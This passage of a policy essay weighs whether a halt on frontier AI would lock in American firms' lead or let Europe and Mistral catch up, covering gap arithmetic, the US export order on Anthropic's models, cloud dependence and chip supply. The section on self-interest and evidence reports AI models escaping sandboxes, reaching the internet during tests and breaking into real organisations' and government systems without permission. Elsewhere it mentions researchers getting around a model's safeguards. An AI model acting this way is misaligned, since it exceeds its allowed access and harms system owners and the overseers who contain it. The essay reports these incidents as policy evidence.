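The second premise holds only for some kinds of halt. A low compute cap or a broad ban on training research would stop Mistral well below the American level, while a ceiling at today's frontier would leave it room to catch up. Constantin reports that Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year, but under MIRI's cap it could use very little of that capacity to train large models.

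The low cap is the clearest case of lock-in because it exempts existing models. An American model trained with a hundred times the permitted computation would stay on sale, and nobody could lawfully train another like it. Its value would depend partly on its quality but mostly on the ban. Negotiators could avoid this by also limiting the use of the strongest existing models, but that would take useful services away from customers and meet far more resistance.

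Defenders of the lock-in argument can reply that negotiation may change a halt designed to avoid lock-in. The leading companies would have a strong interest in the exact level of the limit, and they would know the capability of their unreleased models while European governments would not. They might also persuade officials that companies that are behind and have weaker safeguards should stop sooner. This is a good reason to distrust a halt whose terms the companies write, but not one with a published limit that European inspectors can check for themselves.

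Abbou's remark, intended as a dismissal, also weakens the second premise. If European developers are so far behind that a debate about the frontier is irrelevant to them, it would be some time before a limit at the frontier held them back.

### What a frozen lead would be worth

The strongest argument for the third premise is that a halt could make AI models hold their value for longer. At present, they lose it quickly. A company might spend €3 billion on a new model and see a competitor overtake it six months later. To recover its money in that time, it would have to earn €500 million a month above its running costs. If a halt kept the model at the top for five years, €50 million a month would be enough, and the company would not have to pay for a successor.

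That argument assumes that nobody else reaches the same level. If a halt capped models at today's frontier, developers of open-weight models would probably reach it. Their models were an average of 8 points behind the best closed models in 2026. If they kept improving by 14 points a year, the frontier's usual rate, they would close a gap of that size in about seven months. Even a developer starting from the 157 points that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored in July would reach Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in about fifteen months. Once anyone could download a model as good as Anthropic's, European hosts could offer it for little more than the cost of running it, and Anthropic could no longer charge a large premium.

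A low compute cap would slow this process but not stop it entirely. Developers could still distil a stronger model within the limit on further training. The leaders could partly defend against this, because distillation needs many answers from the stronger model, and the owner of a closed model can block customers who seem to be collecting them.

Other advantages would last longer than the lead in capability:

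- Customers: a company that has built its software around an American model, trained its staff on it and connected it to internal systems will not move for a slightly cheaper equivalent.
- Data: the leaders see more of what users ask for and where models fail. They could use this to improve products and to adapt models within the permitted limits, though it would be worth less while nobody could train a larger model.
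- Revenue: sales would continue while spending on new frontier models fell. The leaders could put the difference into data centres, lower prices or buying promising European companies.
- Unreleased models: if the terms allowed it, a company could keep its stronger internal models in reserve and release them one at a time as competitors approached.

The leaders already have these advantages, and a halt would mainly change how much they matter. Customers have a reason to reconsider their supplier when models improve every few months. Without those improvements, existing relationships would count for more. A European newcomer with a model of equal quality would then have to win customers through price, service or legal independence.

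A full halt would also cost the leading companies a great deal. AFP reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were each preparing a stock market listing at a valuation close to $1 trillion, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Investors who believe such numbers are paying largely for future models, which a halt would forbid. The leaders could end up with a secure position in a much smaller market than they had promised their shareholders, which makes a halt an odd thing for them to want on commercial grounds alone. Pacing suits them better because, in Amodei's version, progress "will still seem fast".

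### Who sets the prices and terms

The best-known European statement of the fourth premise is in Mensch's essay "Build or surrender", where he warns that the owner of a closed model sets the terms. He thinks abandoning frontier models would leave Europe in "a regime of economic dependence unprecedented in the history of civilizations". That claim is extravagant, given the dependence many European countries imposed on their colonies, but his point about control is sound.

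On prices, the premise is weaker than it looks. A supplier can charge only as much as its product is worth to the customer compared with the next best choice:

highest price = price of the alternative + extra value to the customer

If a bank can complete a coding task with an open-weight model for €2, and the better American model saves it another €3 of an engineer's time, the American company can charge up to €5. Competition among three American companies will probably push the price well below that. The €3 advantage shrinks towards zero under a ceiling that lets others catch up, but it could last for years under a low cap, and the American companies might learn to avoid undercutting each other. Their power over European customers therefore depends on the second and third premises.

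The premise is much stronger on access, as the American order to Anthropic in June showed. The German broadcaster DW reports that the order cut off foreign users from both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, France's advisory council on AI and digital policy, concluded that Washington was in effect treating large language models as strategic assets and that access to them had become conditional.

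Competition among the three companies does not protect Europe's access, because the American government could give them all the same order. But the June order shows that Europe can lose access without a halt, since the government used its power to cut off foreign users while the companies were racing. A halt would make this power more valuable if it also kept Europe from building a substitute.

### Self-interest and evidence

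Many of the September statements are about why the Americans want to slow down. Their motives matter when deciding how much to trust them, but don't show whether AI is dangerous, since people can profit from warning about a real danger. Judging whether Amodei is right requires looking at what the models do.

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. AFP reports that OpenAI did delay its own listing and gave AI safety as the reason. That delay and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra are at least some evidence that the warnings are not only marketing, since a company can lose a good deal of money by holding back a finished model while competitors sell theirs.

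Mistral also acknowledges the danger. It said in September that AI models become powerful actors when they have tools and some freedom to act, and that careless use of AI agents had led to serious consequences in recent months. It proposes suitable computing infrastructure, supervision and strict separation of access rights. Mistral and Anthropic agree that agents can do harm but disagree about the cause. If the cause is careless deployment, companies can keep improving their models and contain them properly, but better infrastructure will not be enough if the danger grows with capability faster than containment improves.

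The incidents of 2026 only partly support Mensch's explanation. An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in the summer, and about a month later an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission. Negligence might well explain one company's record, but Anthropic also disclosed in July that Claude models had reached the internet during tests three times and broken into an organisation's real systems each time. Either both of the world's leading developers are negligent or containment is harder than Mensch suggests. Mistral's own record is weak evidence so far because its models are less capable.

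European companies have their own commercial interests. Mistral was raising €3 billion the month Mensch refused to slow down, and investors would have paid less for a company that could not build its next model. It also sells the kind of AI agent monitoring it recommends, and in its proposals for European policy it asks governments to "drive demand for homegrown AI". Proton competes with American technology companies for customers who care about privacy, and Hugging Face's business depends on developers continuing to publish models. These interests don't make their criticism wrong, but a European government should treat Mensch's assurances about safety as cautiously as Amodei's about competition.

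### Whether Europe would do better without a halt

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. American firms are already ahead without a halt, their lead already has commercial value, and they and their government can already dictate terms. A halt would add only what the second premise describes, that followers could not catch up. Europe would lose from this only if its developers would otherwise have caught up, or at least come closer.

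Suppose Mistral is 20 points behind when a low cap takes effect, and the cap holds that gap constant for three years. If Mistral would otherwise have cut the gap to 5 points, the halt leaves Europe 15 points further behind than it would have been. If the gap would have grown to 40, the halt leaves Europe 20 points closer, though Mistral's engineers still lose three years of experience with larger models. European executives seldom made this comparison in September. They pointed out that they needed to catch up, but that doesn't show that they would have. The case for catching up during a halt therefore depends heavily on how the gap would be likely to change without one.

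The argument depends on claims like Mensch's prediction that Mistral's next generation will close the gap "very significantly". That prediction rests on the money Mistral has been raising for larger training runs, and European officials will be able to check it against independent tests when the next models appear.

In *Europe 2031*, a popular fictional scenario, Europe becomes dependent even though there is no halt. A group of AI experts published it on 11 June 2026, a day before Washington cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. As Caudron recounts the plot, a European civil servant fails to persuade her superiors to invest faster, and by 2031 the EU is close to breaking up. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely this is. But anyone who finds it plausible has to believe that the race could do to Europe what Mensch fears a slowdown would do, unless Europe invests on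 something like the American and Chinese scale.

Caudron rejects the scenario's advice to buy much more computing power. He argues that no superpower could use its AI as a military or economic weapon without bringing down the world order it also depends on. The order to Anthropic in June is evidence against this, since Washington restricted access and the world order survived. Caudron's claim is more plausible for a complete and lasting cut-off, which would also lose American companies their European customers. If he is right about that, being behind would be less dangerous for Europe than Mensch thinks, whether a halt or the race kept it behind.

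## The argument that a halt would let Europe catch up

Europe may fall further behind in AI even if nobody halts anything. If so, it might do better in a world where the leaders have to stop. The levelling argument is the claim that a halt would narrow the gap between Europe and the leaders, or at least stop it from growing:

1. Without a halt, the gap will grow.
2. A halt stops the leaders first.
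3. Followers may go on improving until they reach the limit.
4. Once the best models stop improving, the advantage moves to whoever applies them best, and Europe is stronger there.
5. Europe therefore gains compared with what would otherwise happen.

Europe could gain from the halt and still be behind when it ends. The second premise is true if the halt only bars models beyond today's frontier, but false if it sets a low compute cap, which would stop Mistral as well.

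### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone seems to have made the whole argument for Europe. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, comes closest with one of its five scenarios for AI. In "Plateau", AI progress runs into diminishing returns, "Europe closes the capability gap while open-weight models spread", and competition moves to deploying AI and integrating it into existing businesses. This is close to the third and fourth premises. But the plateau comes from technical limits such as a shortage of training data, and European developers face no legal ban. The think tank considers pauses under another scenario, "Diplomacy", where it emphasises the influence Europe could gain from its experience with regulation.

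The prospect of followers catching up is more familiar as an objection to slowing down. *Pause For Thought*, an older Astral Codex Ten blog post, says the biggest disadvantage of a long pause is that it gives "bad actors (eg China)" time to catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, raises the same objection to Amodei's September proposal. A European could agree with both that followers would catch up, and welcome it in Europe's case.

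Europeans who would gain from catching up have mostly argued that a halt would not help them. Loeve and colleagues quote the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, who saw American self-interest in "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". He was assuming that followers would have to slow down too, which contradicts the third premise. European companies also have a commercial reason to avoid the argument, since Mistral would find it hard to tell investors that its plan for catching up depends on a ban on its competitors' work.

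### A simple model of the gap

Suppose a follower is G points behind the leader on an index of capability. The leader improves by a points a year and the follower by b. After t years without a halt:

gap = G + (a − b) × t

If a halt keeps the leader at its present level but lets the follower continue, the follower closes the gap, G, in G ÷ b years, where b is the follower's progress per year. The gap stays at G if the halt stops both of them.

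The table is an illustration. It uses a gap of 14 points, about one year of recent frontier progress, and invented values of b.

| Follower's pace (b) | Gap after 3 years without a halt, leader gains 14 a year | Gap after 3 years without a halt, leader gains 28 a year | Time to catch up if only the leader stops | Gap if everyone stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points a year | 45.5 | 87.5 | 4 years | 14 |
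| 7 points a year | 35 | 77 | 2 years | 14 |
| 14 points a year | 14 | 56 | 1 year | 14 |
| 21 points a year | Follower leads by 7 | 35 | 8 months | 14 |

Until the follower catches up, a ceiling on the leader makes the gap a × t points smaller than it would have been. That amount does not depend on b, so even a slow follower benefits from all the progress the leader forgoes. A stop on everyone makes the gap (a − b) × t points smaller, which helps the follower only if the leader was improving faster. If the leader gains 14 points a year, the follower in the last row would lose from such a stop, because it would otherwise have caught up in two years but instead stays 14 points behind.

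If a halt stops all developers, the argument that it would help Europe catch up depends entirely on the premise that the gap would otherwise have widened. A cap on model capability could help Europe catch up even if the gap would have stayed the same, provided Europe keeps up its pace.

Mistral's real gap is probably somewhat wider than 14 points, which would make the catch-up times proportionally longer. The model also treats *a* and *b* as constants, but AI is now changing *a*, and a halt might change *b*.

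### Automated research and the leader's pace

The best evidence on the leader's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR found that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

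Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the whole frontier sped up by that factor from 14 points a year, it would now gain about 27 points a year. That is close to the rate in the public record, where the 11-point rise between June and November equals 26 points a year, though five months is a short period.

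The estimate is fragile, however. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, or about 20 points a year. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

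The scores of public models alone would not have shown whether progress had accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these scores also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. A European government that watches only released models could therefore miss an acceleration for some time. Even the public models' research abilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

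*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why this could speed up further. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, because it takes decades to raise and train more researchers, while AI labour grows hundreds of times faster. If people and AI systems each do one unit of research, and in the next year AI labour grows tenfold and human labour by 4 percent, the total rises from 2 units to about 11. Progress would rise by less, because researchers also need chips for their experiments, and more researchers do not produce more chips.

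A follower benefits much less from this process. It can rent the leaders' public models for research, but the leaders have stronger ones in-house and far more chips to run them on. If the leader's yearly gain doubled from 14 to 28 to 56 points, a follower gaining a steady 14 points a year would go from 14 points behind to 70 in three years. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Puel (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* that most recent outside reports cannot rule out a drastic acceleration within one to two years, which is a much weaker claim than predicting one.

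Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical about the consequences. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, so a doubled pace on the index could mean much less than a doubled pace in ordinary work. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on capability. If they are right, Europe could fall well behind on benchmarks without falling as far behind economically.

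For Mistral, the first premise is likely but not certain. Its Medium models improved by about 7 points in a year, and at that pace the gap grows under every estimate of how fast the leader is improving. The jump to Large 4 was faster, equivalent to perhaps 20 to 35 points a year, which would hold the gap steady or even narrow it if Mistral could sustain that pace. But a single jump made with much more computation is weak evidence that Mistral can do so.

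### The follower's pace during a halt

For the third premise to hold, followers need more than permission to continue, because some of their progress comes from the leader. Followers read what leaders publish, hire their former employees and train on the outputs of stronger models. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader that stopped would no longer speed up others' progress in this way.

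Suppose that half of the 14 points a follower gains each year comes from the leader's newest discoveries. If the follower lost that half the day the halt began, it would need two years instead of one to close a 14-point gap. In practice the loss would probably come later, because a follower that is a year behind still has a year of the leader's old work to learn from, and under a ceiling it never has to go beyond that work. It would slow down mostly near the end, when it had learned what it could from the work the leaders had released.

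It is doubtful that the leading companies would disclose much. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details might speed up its competitors. It evidently does not intend to share its methods, and a halt would not change that unless the terms required the leading companies to publish methods below the ceiling.

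During a halt, the outputs that followers have already collected from the leader's models would remain useful, and those models would stop improving. But a model trained mainly on another model's answers usually ends up somewhat weaker than the original, so copying alone might not close the last few points of the gap.

More efficient training would help much more, because the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. If matching today's best model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, Mistral's present cluster would need more than eight years to do it. After two years of efficiency gains, it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or eleven months on the same chips.

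At present, though, the leaders find many of those gains. The scenario *Europe 2031* argues that efficiency gains are much easier to find with plenty of computing power. This would be a problem for European researchers working alone. A halt that banned better training methods would remove the gains altogether, and Mistral could then keep improving only by buying more chips. With the sixfold expansion it plans for the coming year, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 months. So b would still be positive under a strict research ban, but it would depend on how much money Mistral could raise and whether it could get the chips.

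### How long the leaders would wait

Even a follower with a steady pace needs the halt to last G ÷ b years. An American government worried about China would have a reason to end it sooner. *Pause For Thought* discusses the "surgical pause", the idea that if the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the right pause lasts just under two years, because that gives the leader the most time for safety research while still letting it finish first.

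In a surgical pause, the leader plans to stop for slightly less time than its closest rival would need to catch up, which is G ÷ b in the model. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, would need only about seven months to reach a frozen frontier, so a pause aimed at China would be shorter than that. A European follower that started 14 points behind and gained 14 points a year would still be about 6 points behind when the Americans started again.

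The United States could accept a much longer halt if China were bound as well. But a treaty strict enough to satisfy both countries would be unlikely to exempt France, because its purpose would be to stop anyone from reaching dangerous levels of capability. Europe would then have time to catch up only if the common limit were above the level of Mistral's models.

Voluntary delays are far too short to help followers catch up. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety work during its delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial". A follower gaining 14 points a year gains 1.6 in six weeks, and OpenAI and Google have not promised to wait.

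Europe could lose its gains soon after a halt ended, because the leaders could keep earning money during it and, if the terms allowed, buying chips. Suppose a follower has fully caught up when the halt ends, and the leader resumes at 28 points a year while the follower gains 14. The old 14-point gap would return after one year. To keep its gains, Europe would have to use the halt to build data centres and teams as well as better models. The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar point about a takeoff, in which AI automates its own development. It says the necessary capabilities "must already be in place", because Europe could not build them fast enough after a takeoff began.

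### Whether Europe is stronger at applying AI

The first half of the fourth premise is plausible. Suppose a carmaker needs 18 months to fit a model into its production system, test it and satisfy its safety inspectors. If a better model comes out every six months, the carmaker's model is three generations old on the day it goes into use, and a rival that started later may have a better system. Some companies will therefore sensibly wait. If models stop improving, the work keeps its value for longer, and companies with specialised knowledge and good data have more time to benefit from it.

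Europe has a lot of industry in which to do this. The International Federation of Robotics counted 429 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in Germany in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States, though China had 470. *The smart second mover*, a Silicon Continent essay on European economic policy, bases its strategy on this strength: "Our primary advantage is not invention, but integration."

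The data on AI use are less favorable to Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. Among large companies, the share was 55 percent. The overall share ranged from 42 percent in Denmark to about 5 percent in Romania. Official American figures are not comparable, because they include smaller companies and are based on a narrower question. The European Investment Bank's 2025 survey found that similar shares of EU and American companies used generative AI, but that the American companies used it in more parts of the business. These figures are a year old in a fast-moving field, and the number of companies using AI is a poor measure of how much they gain from it. Still, the figures suggest that Europe is roughly keeping up in the use of AI rather than ahead.

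Applying AI also takes computing power, and Europe has only 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the Centre for Future Generations. European factories could rent what they lack from American companies, but some of the profit would then go to those companies. Silicon Continent warns of this danger, noting that European telecoms companies became "dumb pipes" for American technology firms and that hotels pay up to 30 percent to a single booking platform, although that platform is European. A halt would give European industry more time to avoid the same fate, but it would not ensure that companies used the time well.

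Caudron denies that a gap in capability translates directly into a gap in usefulness. He compares frontier models to Ferraris, which would not improve transport in Paris, where cargo bikes and minibuses work better. If he is right, Europe can already compete on applications and does not need a halt. If he is wrong because stronger models keep making new applications possible, a halt would improve Europe's relative position but also deprive European companies of those applications. Neither Caudron nor Silicon Continent calls for a halt. Both argue that Europe should use AI now, and Silicon Continent adds that companies should experiment before regulators step in.

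Capping AI models at today's frontier would probably help Europe catch up in models, provided the cap lasted more than a year or so and left Mistral free to do research. The further claim that Europe would end up ahead by applying the models has much less support.

### Gaining rank and gaining safety

A state can also want a halt for reasons that have nothing to do with its rank. It may bear the risks of a technology that it neither controls nor profits from very much. A rough sum shows why its view can differ from the leader's:

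value of going on = benefits received − chance of disaster × loss

The United States and the EU could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether to continue frontier development. In a hypothetical case, another year of development brings the United States €500 billion in benefits and the EU €100 billion, but it also carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs each of them €20 trillion. The expected loss is €200 billion each, which leaves the United States €300 billion ahead and the EU €100 billion behind.

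The example assumes that the disaster would be equally bad for Europe and the United States. That seems fair for some dangers, since a swarm of AI agents that took over machines across the internet would take over European ones too. But Europe could also share the benefits. If American AI discovered a cure for a common cancer, Europeans would gain almost as much as Americans. If the benefits reach Europe as readily as the dangers, the argument for a separate European interest is weaker.

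Europe also has little control over how careful the leading companies are, and little independent information about AI's risks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that details about them have come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which was an improvement, but its work amounted to about two and a half full-time people and depended on the company's permission. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. European governments have no part in making such judgments,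 although they have a stake in them.

Caudron comes close to stating this interest when he describes middle powers as having "little to gain and a lot to lose". He proposes that Europe leave the race, which would save money but would not protect Europe from an accident in California. His description is a better argument for seeking limits on those still racing. Von der Leyen went some way in this direction in September, when she backed a slowdown and wanted to bring the leading developers together to discuss rules, according to *IA : Ursula von der Leyen soutient à son tour le ralentissement* (Rahmoune, 2026).

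The two motives lead to different demands. A government that wants to catch up should ask for a ceiling that stops the leading companies but lets its own keep developing until they reach it. A government that wants safety should also worry about its own companies, particularly as they approach the ceiling, and should want inspections in its own data centres. It may prefer a stop on everyone, even though that would not narrow the gap. A useful way to test any European proposal is to ask whether its supporters would still want it if Mistral had to stop too.

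The motives for digital sovereignty and for a halt overlap in one respect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats the concentration of power as a danger in itself, and recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. On that view, a smaller gap between Europe and the US would make Europe safer even if no model malfunctioned. But inspectors would also have more developers near the frontier to watch.

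States with no frontier developer have a simpler choice, because they have no company that could catch up. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* accepts that Australia "will not build the frontier" but gives middle powers a role in drafting a pause. The paper proposes starting with measures that need less trust, such as direct lines between major powers for use when an automated system raises a false alarm. Many EU members, such as Romania and Portugal, are in the same position. They would gain little if Mistral caught up with Anthropic, except perhaps a European supplier, but they would share the danger if something went wrong.

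## Europe's access to American models and chips during a halt

Companies in Romania and Portugal will use foreign AI whether or not Mistral catches up with Anthropic. It matters more to them whether someone could take that AI away. Even if Mistral drew level with the American leaders, it might still be unable to buy chips for its next model. A country with no AI developer would be fairly safe if nobody could switch off the models it used.

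A halt could make it easier for the US to cut off Europe's access, because officials would have a list of permitted models and a register of large data centres. It could also make this harder if the US government accepted common rules in an area where it can now act alone. Which effect is stronger depends on the layer of technology, such as models or chips.

| Layer | Who can cut Europe off now | Who could under a halt with monitored sites | How soon Europe would feel it |
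|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American models | The developer or the US government | The same, plus whoever keeps the list of permitted models | Within hours |
| American cloud services | The provider or the US government | The same, plus inspectors at large sites | Within hours or days |
| AI chips | The chip companies, their Asian manufacturers or the US government | The same, plus anyone who can order monitored chips to stop | Over years if sales stop, at once if someone disables the chips |
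| Chipmaking machines | Nobody easily, since Europe is the supplier | Nobody easily, though inspectors might influence sales | Not applicable |

### The wait for Mythos

A company, Anthropic, was the first to withhold a model from Europeans in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their systems, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most of the first members of this programme, Project Glasswing, were American. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model.

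No EU body could use Anthropic's Mythos model. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use, according to The Next Web. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May. Anthropic met Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May and then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

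The two sides needed more than three months to agree on terms. One difficulty was how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while European bodies used the model. ENISA began testing Mythos 5, a later version, in September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use it only for defence and did not receive the newest version, Mythos 5.1. NATO is also among the roughly 200 organisations now in the programme.

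OpenAI was much quicker. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Both companies were subject to the same American law, so much of the difference probably came from their own choices, although a US order in June also disrupted the talks over Mythos.

The EU has some power of its own. Its AI Office could enforce the AI Act's duties on the most powerful models from 2 August, and a Commission spokesman had said in the spring that it would then secure access to Mythos if necessary (quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The Commission has not said whether this threat helped. In any case, a regulator's right to examine a model does not entitle a bank or a hospital to use it.

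### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the company received an export control order barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms this, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official as saying that the Commerce Department sent the order.

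According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models kept working.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, but if its tests were right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere.

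On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Europeans and Americans had lost access to the models at the same time, but approved American organisations got Mythos back first.

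The Commission answered that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (quoted in Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). The economic damage in Europe was probably modest, because customers could switch to older Claude models or to models from OpenAI and Google.

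### What American law says about foreign users

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send one without first publishing a general rule or consulting anyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the legal basis was new because the letter treated a model itself as controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export.

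The second claim contradicts the department's advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that authority in June. One provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order also covered ordinary civilians in countries such as Belgium. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued to overturn the order.

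No general American rule now bars Europeans from frontier models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of some model weights, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally removed most of it in November 2026. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary and expressly creates no licensing requirement.

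HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary it is, since the order to Anthropic came ten days later. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first. Anthropic has promised American officials expanded early access to its most advanced models. Europe's access therefore depends on the discretion of American officials rather than on a standing ban, and a company that wants a smooth release has good reason to consult Washington before Brussels.

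Under a halt, someone would have to decide which existing models remain permitted. If an international body kept the list of permitted models and the United States agreed not to add its own limits, the US government would find it harder to restrict foreign access by letter. If an American agency kept the list, it could attach conditions on foreign use to every approval and would no longer have to stretch export law to impose them.

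### Cloud services

American companies hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market. The other providers, with about 30 percent, would need more than three times their present capacity to replace them, and customers would have to move their data and software. Losing a cloud provider would therefore hurt most companies much more than losing one model. Mayer Brown warns that if remote use counts as an export, the reasoning of the June letter could extend to many cloud products, especially security tools.

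Europe has even fewer alternatives for demanding AI work. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) cites a ranking of companies that rent out clusters of AI chips. Only three based in the EU are in its top three tiers: Nebius, Scaleway and GCORE. Nebius, the highest ranked of the three, exists in its present form because the Russian company Yandex split up in 2024. Mistral is outside those tiers, but the testers classed its cluster as unavailable rather than poor.

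Under a halt like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, large cloud data centres would become monitored sites. Inspectors would have no authority over the ordinary use of existing models, but an inspection dispute could still interrupt that use, because owners would have to switch off chips whose activity inspectors could not verify. The US government would keep its current power over American cloud companies unless the agreement removed it.

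### Chips and the machines that make them

The US government claims authority over advanced AI chips made abroad because the factories use American technology. A new Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, keeps that authority worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists five countries, none of them in the EU, that now need licences because of the risk that chips will reach China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

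European data centres still have to watch whom they serve. The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

processing performance = trillions of operations a second × bits per operation

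An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. A gigafactory with 100,000 such chips would cross it by renting less than 1 percent of its capacity to a Chinese developer. The control also covers later changes in how an owner uses the chips, so a European consortium that had already bought and installed them could still need American permission to take on a new customer.

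The EU has tried to secure its chip supply through agreements. According to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), the Commission has followed the EU–US trade deal with letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactory consortia "seamless access to necessary hardware". A letter of intent normally records a plan and leaves the binding terms to later contracts. More importantly, the companies cannot promise export licences, which only the US government can grant.

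In an August 2025 joint statement published by the US Commerce Department, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones. The United States promised only that it "will endeavor to facilitate such exports" once those requirements are in place. An order of $40 billion would buy about 1.3 million H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, about twice the minimum for all seven gigafactories.

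The letters may still help Europe get chips earlier. Barczentewicz cites estimates that AI will take about 60 percent of the output of TSMC's most advanced mass-production process in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. New factories take years to build. The hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Without early orders, European buyers could face a chip shortage even if every government wanted them to be supplied.

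A ban on chip sales would hurt Europe slowly, because chips keep working after the seller stops delivering. If they last five years and a data centre replaces a fifth of them each year, then:

share still running = 1 − years since the ban ÷ 5

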